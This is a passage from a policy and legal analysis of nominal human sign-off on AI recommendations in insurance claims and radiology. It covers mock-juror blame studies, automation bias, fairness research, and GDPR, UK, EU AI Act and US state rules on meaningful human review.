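Tobia and colleagues didn't test a version without AI, so their results can't show whether using it makes a doctor more or less exposed to blame. They also measured average ratings, which don't show what share of people would find the doctor liable. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, describes a later study that filled both gaps. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In another, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after delayed treatment.

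In a second experiment, the same team tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. In both versions of the case, the AI flagged the brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist disagreed. One group read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, while the other read that the radiologist had interpreted it both before and after seeing the result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gives the exact figures for the last two rows of the table.

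| What jurors read about the missed brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| First study: no AI | 56% |
| First study: AI missed it too | 50% |
| First study: AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About a third |
| First study: AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| Second study: AI found it, radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| Second study: AI found it, radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

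When the AI made the same mistake, the radiologist was blamed only slightly less, and with five groups drawn from about 1,300 people, the drop from 56% to 50% could be chance. The increase to nearly 75% when the AI was right was much larger. A radiologist who sometimes disagrees with the software may therefore face more blame overall than one who works without it.

Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic", and Garris reports that once jurors knew AI made errors, they had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it. An insurer that measured its software's error rate, as Green's proposal for testing oversight would require, could use the figure to defend a handler who had overridden a recommendation. It would also help customers argue that a handler should have checked a recommendation.

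Reading the scan first seems to have removed most of the penalty. The 52.9% is close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI, although they come from different studies. This may have helped because jurors valued a judgment made without the AI, or because they gave the radiologist credit for looking twice. A third group, reading about a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the AI's result, would have separated these explanations.

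The laboratory evidence also favours having reviewers judge first, because doing so helps them catch errors. The mock-juror result gives reviewers a selfish reason to want this arrangement too. The drawback is again time, as Bernstein acknowledged to the managed-care journal AJMC (2026).

### Whether following is safer for the person who signs

These results give reviewers an incentive to agree with the machine, and a rough calculation shows how strong it might be. Suppose a reviewer has two options, a mistake either way would do the same harm, and x is the chance that the recommendation is wrong. In the first radiology study, about 50% of jurors blamed a radiologist who made the same mistake as the AI, and about 75% blamed one who wrongly disagreed with it.

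Risk of blame from following = x × 50%

Risk of blame from overriding = (1 − x) × 75%

The two risks are equal when x is 60%. A reviewer who wanted only to avoid blame would follow a recommendation he thought was probably wrong, as long as he was less than 60% sure it was wrong. If he had recorded his own view first, and the figure for overriding fell to 53%, he would override at about 51%. The incentive would matter mainly in close cases. A reviewer who has read "split clean through" in a plumber's report should be well over 60% sure.

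In practice, mistakes rarely do equal harm. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI's warning may leave a patient with brain damage, while one who wrongly accepts it may only order another scan. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists therefore have strong reasons not to disagree with the AI, and that this causes patients unnecessary tests and worry.

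The incentive is different in insurance, because only one of the reviewer's two possible mistakes harms the customer. Dolan can complain or sue if her handler wrongly refuses her claim, but if he wrongly pays it, the insurer loses money and no jury hears about it. Fear of an outside verdict should therefore push him towards paying, whatever the software recommends. The pressure to approve a recommended denial has to come from inside the company, through the thirty-minute override and the supervisor who must agree to it. The mock-juror studies didn't test this kind of pressure. The Polish clerks seem to have felt it, though, and Albright's explanation of how Kentucky's bail judges protected themselves depends on something similar.

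A handler would be in the worst position before a jury if he had refused a claim that the software recommended paying. If the medical results carry over to insurance, jurors would treat him like the radiologist who missed what the AI had found. This would rarely happen at an insurer that approves clear cases automatically.

### Mock verdicts and real claims

The 75% figure doesn't mean radiologists would lose three-quarters of such lawsuits. Tobia and colleagues point out that only a fraction of malpractice cases reach a jury, and that real jurors would probably hear opposing experts argue about whether the doctor should have trusted the AI. Both sides still consider the expected verdict when they negotiate a settlement.

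Few real cases exist to compare with the experiments. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than the fact that the system produced it.

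*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the human professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. It adds that doctors could eventually be negligent if they ignore a tool that has become part of normal care. If so, the law would reinforce the penalty that mock jurors already impose for overriding AI.

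Claims reviewers are less exposed to legal liability than treating doctors in at least one respect. In the American lawsuits over PxDx and nH Predict, patients sued the insurers over how the companies made decisions. A medical director in those cases is more likely to be a witness than to have to pay damages.

### Whether the signature shields the company

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone implies that people will blame the reviewer even when he had little control. One experiment suggests that they blame him less if they know how little control he had. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) gave 300 young adults a case in which a legal recommendation had given too little weight to mitigating information. The human reviewer either did the analysis himself with an AI search tool, checked an AI recommendation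 that he could revise, or mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the AI's output.

| Reviewer's role | Responsibility of the reviewer (1–7) | Responsibility of the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the analysis himself | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Could inspect the evidence and revise the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Mainly confirmed it | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The third reviewer's job is close to a bare sign-off, and participants held the AI more responsible than him. This doesn't refute Elish, because participants knew from the vignette exactly what the reviewer could and couldn't do, while newspaper readers after an accident often learn only who was at the controls. A customer who gets a letter with the handler's name on it is in a similar position to those readers.

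The study is also weak evidence. The three versions changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and his chance to intervene at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Liu and Li also have no records of the survey platform, the questionnaire's language or exactly how they assigned people to groups.

More importantly for insurance, participants could rate only the reviewer and the AI. An AI can't pay compensation or answer to a regulator, so holding it responsible doesn't settle whether the company that bought it, the firm that built it or nobody should bear the cost.

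*From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises earlier research in which the public mostly held doctors responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while doctors more often held developers and institutions responsible. In a European survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Doctors have an interest in sharing the blame, so their answers are poor evidence of who will be held responsible.

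*From Assistance to Autonomy* also reports that people blame institutions more after harm involving AI. If that holds for insurers, they have a reason to want a human signature, but it doesn't show that the signature reduces the blame on them. A direct test would show participants the same wrong denial with no reviewer, with a reviewer who had six minutes, and with one who read the whole file. Participants would then divide responsibility among the reviewer, the insurer and the software's maker. None of the experiments described here did this, so the claim that a human in the loop protects the company from public blame remains a plausible guess.

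### What makes a decision seem fair

People affected by a decision may care less about who is to blame than about whether the process was fair to them. Researchers distinguish procedural fairness, which concerns the process itself, from informational fairness. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) defines informational fairness as whether people believe they received adequate information about the process.

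Explanations, human oversight and a right to appeal are often offered together, so a survey about the combination can't show which of them people value. Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, examined them separately. They found that the chance to contest a decision made it seem fairer, but found no evidence that human oversight did.

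This result is awkward for insurers that offer a human in the loop as their main reassurance. Oversight may still matter to people, since one experiment can miss a small effect, and a sentence about oversight is less vivid than a conversation with someone who listens. But if an insurer has money for only one, the result favours a better appeals process over another human sign-off.

A process can also seem fair without being accurate. Participants in a vignette study read that an appeal exists, but they can't find out whether it works. Dolan might reasonably think better of her insurer because it offers an appeal, even though the second handler will open the same five-line summary. Rasel and colleagues describe an experiment comparing five styles of explanation, in which people's sense of fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style. An insurer could therefore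 improve its fairness ratings by paying more claims, including ones it should reject.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, theorised that people prefer human reviewers because a human seems easier to influence than an algorithm, and they want control over a decision to improve their chance of winning. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review.

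Whether this kind of influence is desirable depends on what changes the reviewer's mind. Dolan should be able to influence her handler by pointing to the second page of the plumber's report. If the handler responds to a confident tone or a threat to call a lawyer, human review will favour customers who are good at arguing, and people too ill or confused to appeal will do worse.

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects’ Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a later study of public-sector AI, found that people affected by decisions wanted help understanding them, support in contesting them, and a proper account of who was responsible. Naming the person who signed off on a decision in the letter provides very little of this.

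### Insurance may be a special case

People don't always prefer human decisions. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States and assigned each to one of four scenarios. Participants rated how acceptable it would be for an employee to make the assessment, and how acceptable for an automated system.

| Scenario | Human assessment acceptable | Automated assessment acceptable |
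|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgages | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentences | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |

Insurance was the only scenario in which participants had no significant preference for humans, because they were much less willing to accept decisions by an insurer's employees than by human decision-makers in the other scenarios. They found automated insurance decisions about as acceptable as automated hiring or mortgage decisions. One participant worried that staff under pressure to meet quotas would make inconsistent and unfair assessments, a concern that applies to an office expecting seventy files a day.

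Some participants also had to choose between accuracy and equal treatment. In the insurance scenario, 78% chose options that favoured accuracy, including 45% who accepted a strong bias towards one group. However, the survey's example of bias was favouritism towards brunettes, and people might have been less tolerant of bias by race or disability. About 12% of the sample said they worked in machine learning, and in the insurance scenario these participants accepted automation more readily than the others.

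In the insurance scenario, a system estimated the risk of heart disease to set premiums. It didn't involve a denied claim, a person approving a recommendation, or an appeal. People might feel differently about denials, because someone who gets a high quote can often try another insurer, while Dolan has already paid for her policy and has water on her kitchen floor.

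## European and British law on nominal human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives customers some rights against decisions made entirely by software. Customers lose these rights if a person approved the decision. British law has its own version of this rule. Companies therefore have a legal reason to add a human signature, and courts and regulators have had to decide when that signature counts as real human involvement.

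### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing of their personal data and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* lists denial of insurance among the examples.

A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, including health data. Under Article 15, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

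These duties depend on the word "solely". Suppose an insurer's software refuses 1,000 claims a month. If no person is involved, the insurer needs one of the three exceptions, must offer a human review to customers who ask for one, and must be able to explain the logic. An employee spending ten seconds per file could approve all the refusals in less than three hours a month, and if those approvals counted as human involvement, none of these duties would apply.

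*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector technology office, LOTI, and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also a compliance task in its own right. An employee's click to approve an AI recommendation can therefore remove the customer's right to ask for a review later.

If a handler gives a claim a genuine, careful review and refuses it, the customer also has no right under Article 22 to a second look, even if the handler missed the software's mistake, as careful reviewers in experiments often did. The customer may still be able to appeal internally or complain under insurance law.

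### When a score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this route in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method in general terms but withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

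The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores in almost all cases.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because only SCHUFA knew how the score had been calculated.

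In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) read the judgment broadly. They take Article 22 to apply when the final decision was decisively based on the automated step, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. If so, an insurer whose handlers almost never rejected a recommendation could no longer rely on their authority to do so.

This reading is less certain to extend to an insurer's own software. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, which created the gap. An insurer that runs both the software and the review has all the information. But the court also wanted to stop companies from getting around Article 22, and that concern applies just as much inside one company.

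The court did not say how strong the reliance has to be, either. A customer's lawyer would probably start with the share of recommendations that handlers accept, but that share is imperfect evidence of reliance. Poland's clerks accepted 99% of the categories their software proposed, and nobody knows how many of those they would have chosen anyway. To measure reliance properly, the insurer would need handlers to decide some files without seeing the recommendation.

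### Uber's reviewers in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with nominal review more directly in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged signs of fraud. The company said that a specialist team had investigated and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this as human involvement.

The appeal court disagreed, finding that the employees' involvement was not much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge they had, or shown that they had really assessed the drivers' cases. The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified not explaining the decisions.

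The Uber case is closer than SCHUFA to human sign-off in insurance, because Uber's staff were approving the output of the company's own software. It suggests that a second signature won't help much in court unless the company can show what the second person did. The judgment doesn't bind courts in other countries, and it depended partly on how little evidence Uber produced, so a company with good records of its reviews might win on similar facts.

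In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). The EDPB's official notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, cites Article 22 and the duty to tell people how a company uses their data. The conduct took place from 2018 to 2022, and 171 people had complained, according to National Law Review.

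Uber denies much of this. The company said it had never automated permanent deactivations and had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*, a news story carried by Formosa Deportiva. It has appealed, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

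The regulator found that no person was involved in the decisions it objected to, so the fine doesn't show how much involvement would have been enough. An €825 million fine for having no human in the loop may even encourage companies to add a token reviewer, since hiring one is easy. The Amsterdam judgment is a better warning against token review.

### What a company has to explain

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the customer asked for the logic behind the check, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets.

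The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

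A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't settle the question in advance by always protecting trade secrets. This is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the source code from the customer without letting the company judge its own claim of secrecy. But it adds another stage to a dispute that may be worth very little money, and most customers will probably give up before reaching it.

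The ruling concerned automated decisions under Article 22. If a person properly reviewed a customer's claim, the customer can't count on the same explanation, so the question of human involvement comes up again before the customer learns anything about the logic behind the decision.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Business groups welcomed this as a clarification. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In another analysis that year, it argued that changing the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

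If full automation were easier to justify, companies would have less reason to pay for token reviewers, and more customers would receive decisions they could formally contest. But companies could also remove reviewers who were catching mistakes.

The change may not happen. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to have dropped it. The member states then agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) summarises that position, including changes on pseudonymised data, excessive requests and breach reporting, but doesn't mention Article 22. This omission is consistent with the change having been dropped but doesn't prove it.

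Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only once the Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until both institutions adopt a new law.

### Britain's meaningful involvement test

Britain has already made full automation easier. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

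Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

A company no longer needs one of the three European exceptions for most of these decisions. It must instead tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British home insurer could therefore let software refuse a claim by itself, as long as it offered these safeguards.

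The stricter rules still apply to sensitive data. Software can't make a significant decision alone using someone's health data unless the person has explicitly consented, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. British data protection law recognises some insurance purposes as a possible public interest, so health insurers may be able to meet the public interest condition. But they still have more to gain than home insurers from showing that a person made the decision.

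The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gave no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". Almost any handler with an override button would have that opportunity. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, which supports the view that a chance to object isn't enough to make someone's involvement meaningful.

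The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but it lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case. A future regulation could therefore make the test stricter or allow nominal reviews to satisfy it.

The most detailed interpretation comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. Its draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five criteria. The reviewer should:

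- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Having a person only design the system or enter the data doesn't count either. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved.

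This is a demanding standard for an office where a handler reviews seventy files a day. It may also discourage the useful practice of letting software decide and having experts reread a random sample. That might catch more errors than having handlers skim every file, but only an insurer whose handlers skim every file could claim human involvement. The ICO's position makes sense as a reading of the law, since a customer outside the sample has had no human review, but it isn't evidence that skimming every file works better.

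A process like Cigna's PxDx, which compares billing codes with a written policy, might fall outside the British rules for another reason. The ICO says that a system doesn't make its own decision when it applies a simple rule that a person has set, and gives the example of a shop rejecting a type of payment card. An insurer could argue that refusing a test because the policy excludes the diagnosis is similar. The argument gets weaker as the rules get more complicated, and a refused medical test matters more to the customer than a rejected card.

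The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and it expected to publish final guidance that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described that code as forthcoming in November. A company should check the latest version before relying on the five criteria, but assuming that the ICO will accept a signature alone would be risky. The regulator's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), already notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

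### Which insurance systems the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Most of its rules on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems, many of which Annex III identifies by their purpose.

| Use | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Pricing and risk assessment for individuals in life and health insurance | Yes |
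| Pricing in home or car insurance | Not listed |
| Handling private insurance claims | Not listed |
| Deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential benefits or healthcare | Yes |

The Act pairs "risk assessment" with pricing, which suggests that the phrase means the assessment a health insurer makes before it sells a policy. A tool like nH Predict would therefore probably not be high-risk if a private insurer used it to manage claims, although someone could argue that scoring a claim is also risk assessment. The same tool could be high-risk if a public health fund used it to decide who was eligible for care, even though a wrong forecast would do the patient the same harm in either case.

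Article 6(3) also exempts some systems on the list that don't pose a significant risk. One exemption covers systems that only perform a preparatory task for an assessment. Software that turns a medical report into a form might qualify, and Ruth Dolan's claim went wrong at that kind of step. The exemptions don't apply if the system profiles people, so software that itself scores an applicant's health risk will rarely qualify.

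Laux and Ruschemeier criticise another exemption, for systems that check patterns in earlier human decisions and aren't meant to replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review. People may rely too heavily on such a system even if it was only meant to support them. The supplier decides for itself whether the exemption applies, without a regulator's prior approval, and the criteria don't specify what the human reviewer must do.

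### Oversight duties and the right to an explanation

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds its own system can be both.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Under Article 14(4)(b), they must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

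Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this is odd, because the deployer controls the reviewers' workload and working conditions, which also affect the bias. They argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that a deployer also has to address the causes it controls. Their interpretation is plausible, but it isn't in the wording of the law.

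Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider wouldn't satisfy Article 14 just by putting a warning about automation bias in the manual, because the article requires oversight to be effective. The experiments on warnings and training give little reason to expect such a warning to help much. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research on the bias.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't have to be solely automated, so a person refused life insurance could ask for an explanation even if an employee had approved the refusal.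 This would close much of the gap left by Article 22 of the GDPR. The right doesn't cover most insurance claims, because the software used for them isn't on the list.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment adopted on 29 June 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The 2028 date was proposed in the draft described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Article 86 is separate from the duties on providers and deployers, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so customers probably can't make much use of it before December 2027 either.

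Claims software that isn't high-risk is still subject to some supervision. In August 2025 EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, published an opinion on AI governance for insurance systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. In it, EIOPA explains to national supervisors how they should apply existing insurance law. They should expect insurers, in proportion to the risk, to have human oversight, records, understandable explanations and a way for customers to seek redress.

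The opinion covers claims like Dolan's, which the AI Act's main duties do not. But it gives her no new right to enforce in court, and an insurer could easily argue that a light check is "proportionate" for a small water claim. Its value to her depends on whether her national supervisor asks how handlers review files.

### Proving automation bias in one case

A customer who blames automation bias for a wrong denial has to prove that the bias influenced the handler's thinking. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a single decision will rarely be enough to prove this. Psychologists identify the bias by comparing many decisions made with and without advice, while a court usually has only one file to examine.

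A simple calculation shows what such comparisons could contribute. Suppose that b is the share of cases that reviewers get wrong without advice, and w is the share they get wrong after wrong advice. If wrong advice never prevents a mistake, the share of the mistakes after wrong advice that the advice caused is

(w − b) ÷ w

If reviewers get 20% of cases wrong alone and 50% wrong after bad advice, the advice caused 60% of the mistakes made after it. Courts are often wary of using group statistics like this to decide what caused an individual mistake, even though 60% exceeds the English civil standard of "more likely than not". Courts in some other European countries require stronger proof.

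The answer also depends on the reviewer's experience. Under the formula, in the study of brain scans, 52% of the mistakes that inexperienced readers made after a false AI finding are attributable to the AI, compared with 25% for moderately experienced readers and none for the most experienced. The study was too small for a court to rely on, but these differences show why an expert would need to know more than the average effect.

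An insurer could find its b and w by planting errors in the queue and having handlers decide some files without advice. A customer can't do this, and Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting a review for a lawsuit would usually cost too much and take too long. They think standardised psychological tests could become an option in the future, but note that researchers still dispute how accurately a well-known test for unconscious prejudice predicts behaviour.

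They expect courts to rely instead on experts who examine the conditions of the review. An expert could look at what the company told reviewers about the bias, or use time stamps to check whether they were paying attention. In an insurance claim, a log showing that the handler never opened a key document would be especially useful. The AI Act requires documentation and records for high-risk systems, but an insurer whose claims software isn't high-risk may not keep them.

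It can also be unclear whether there was a mistake at all. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that every group will be selected at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 75% and the system has missed its target. The employer's reviewer may still consider the process fair, and discrimination law may lead to a third answer. The same problem arises in an insurance dispute over whether a burst in old, dripping plumbing was "sudden". The court has to decide what the right answer was before it can ask why the handler missed it.

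Customers who rely on Article 22 or the British test can avoid most of this, because they need to show how the insurer reached the decision rather than that the handler had a bias. That is still hard, and Laux and Ruschemeier call it almost impossible to prove externally that a person really made a decision. But the GDPR requires companies to demonstrate that they comply, and Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it couldn't show what its reviewers had contributed. Who has to produce the evidence may therefore matter more than the exact definition of human involvement.

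### Dolan's claim under each test

Suppose Dolan's kitchen is in Dublin, where the GDPR and the AI Act apply, or in Leeds, where British rules apply. Her handler read the summary, looked at a photograph and approved the denial without opening the plumber's report.

| Test | What decides the answer | Was her denial solely automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read literally | Whether a person took part | No |
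| SCHUFA | Whether the handler drew strongly on the software's classification | Probably, if the judgment extends to an insurer's own software |
| Amsterdam Uber appeal | Whether the insurer can show that his involvement was more than symbolic | Unclear |
| British Act, with the ICO's draft criteria | Whether his involvement was meaningful in her case | Probably |
| British test for the intelligence services, if it applied | Whether he had an opportunity to reject the recommendation | No |

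The Amsterdam test is hard to apply here because the handler did look at evidence, although the software had chosen it. If the insurer could show that he was experienced and often rejected such recommendations, a court might well accept his involvement as real.

The ICO's criteria are stricter. The reviewer assessed the claim before the letter went out and had formal authority, but he needed a supervisor's agreement to use it. He didn't know that the form omitted broken parts, a limitation a trained reviewer should understand, and he ignored the most relevant document in the file.

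Even if her denial was solely automated, Dolan would have to show that it affected her significantly. The ICO lists the denial of insurance among the factors to consider, and the Austrian case concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month. A refused claim for a ruined kitchen floor should therefore have a good chance of qualifying, though one for a single damaged rug might not.

The consequences would differ between the two cities. In Dublin, the insurer would need an exception, and it would struggle to argue that full automation was necessary for her contract when it already employs handlers. It might have to decide the claim again with a proper review. In Leeds, the automated refusal could be lawful, but the insurer would have to offer her the four safeguards, which it may not have done if it believed the handler's approval was enough.

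The explanation required by the Austrian judgment could help her a great deal or mislead her, depending on how the insurer wrote it. If the insurer listed the facts it had used, she would see the staining and the age of the plumbing, and might notice that the split fitting was missing. If the insurer told her only what different data would have changed the result, it might truthfully say that the software would have recommended payment if there had been no staining. She would then argue about the stains, when the mistake was leaving out the split fitting.

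She has another option that doesn't depend on how much the handler did. The GDPR and its British counterpart entitle people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month of asking, and the completed form about her claim would very probably be covered. She could then compare the form with the plumber's report and see that only one mentions a split fitting.

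## United States rules on human review of insurance denials

Since 2024, at least eight US states have passed laws meant to stop software from refusing health coverage on its own. Some of these laws clearly forbid an insurer's doctor from approving a recommended denial after only one second, while others may allow it.

### Laws against software deciding alone

Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) lets AI do the first review of a prior authorization request, but in decisions about medical necessity, AI can't be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading the request. The rule is weak because an insurer whose doctor clicks "approve" on an AI's recommended denial can cite both the recommendation and the doctor's agreement as bases. A patient could reply that agreeing without looking at the case doesn't add a second basis. A federal judge accepted a similar argument in the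 Cigna case, but Iowa's wording doesn't settle the question.

For requests made from January 1, 2027, Iowa also requires that only a physician in the same or a similar specialty, with the expertise to treat the condition, may refuse a physician's request. That reviewer must sign a statement of the specific reasons. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) gives July 1, 2026 as the effective date for the whole law, but the specialist rules start six months later.

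Even then, Iowa doesn't list any records that the first reviewer must read. It requires a review of the relevant medical records only on appeal, by a different reviewer. The right specialist could therefore sign a letter that software had drafted and probably comply. The best practical check is that the patient's doctor can demand a conversation with a qualified reviewer within seven business days of a denial. A reviewer who never opened the file would have trouble in that conversation, but the law doesn't require the person who signed to take part.

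Georgia dropped the "sole basis" wording that appeared in an earlier version of its bill, Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444*. Under Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026), in force from January 1, 2027, software can't issue a denial until a person has conducted a review in which a "clinical peer participates", and it must not "supersede the judgment" of that peer. The new section doesn't define participation, so a doctor who agrees with the software after one second has arguably participated without having her judgment superseded.

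Texas has the strictest wording about software. For health plans issued or renewed since January 1, 2026, state law bans using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". The law's definition of such systems includes those that only suggest or recommend. On one reading, a denial that a system recommends and a doctor approves is made partly by the system, so it would be illegal even with the doctor's sign-off.

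The bill's history supports the opposite reading. The committee version, Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025), would have banned using software to "suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial. If a physician had ordered the care, it would also have required a physician in the same or a similar specialty to make the decision. Lawmakers removed both provisions, and an insurer can argue that they meant to allow software to make recommendations. The final law also permits software for "administrative support", which might include extracting facts from a medical record. Ruth Dolan's home insurance claim went wrong at a similar step.

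### Laws that say what the reviewer must consider

California's law has been in force since January 1, 2025, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), only a licensed professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary. The professional must decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

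Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) uses almost the same list for prior authorization and took effect on June 11, 2026. A one-second approval should fail in both states, because a reviewer cannot consider three things about a patient in that time. Washington's law lets physicians deny care, as well as other licensed health professionals acting within their scope of practice. Its sponsor said that only physicians should have that power, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026).

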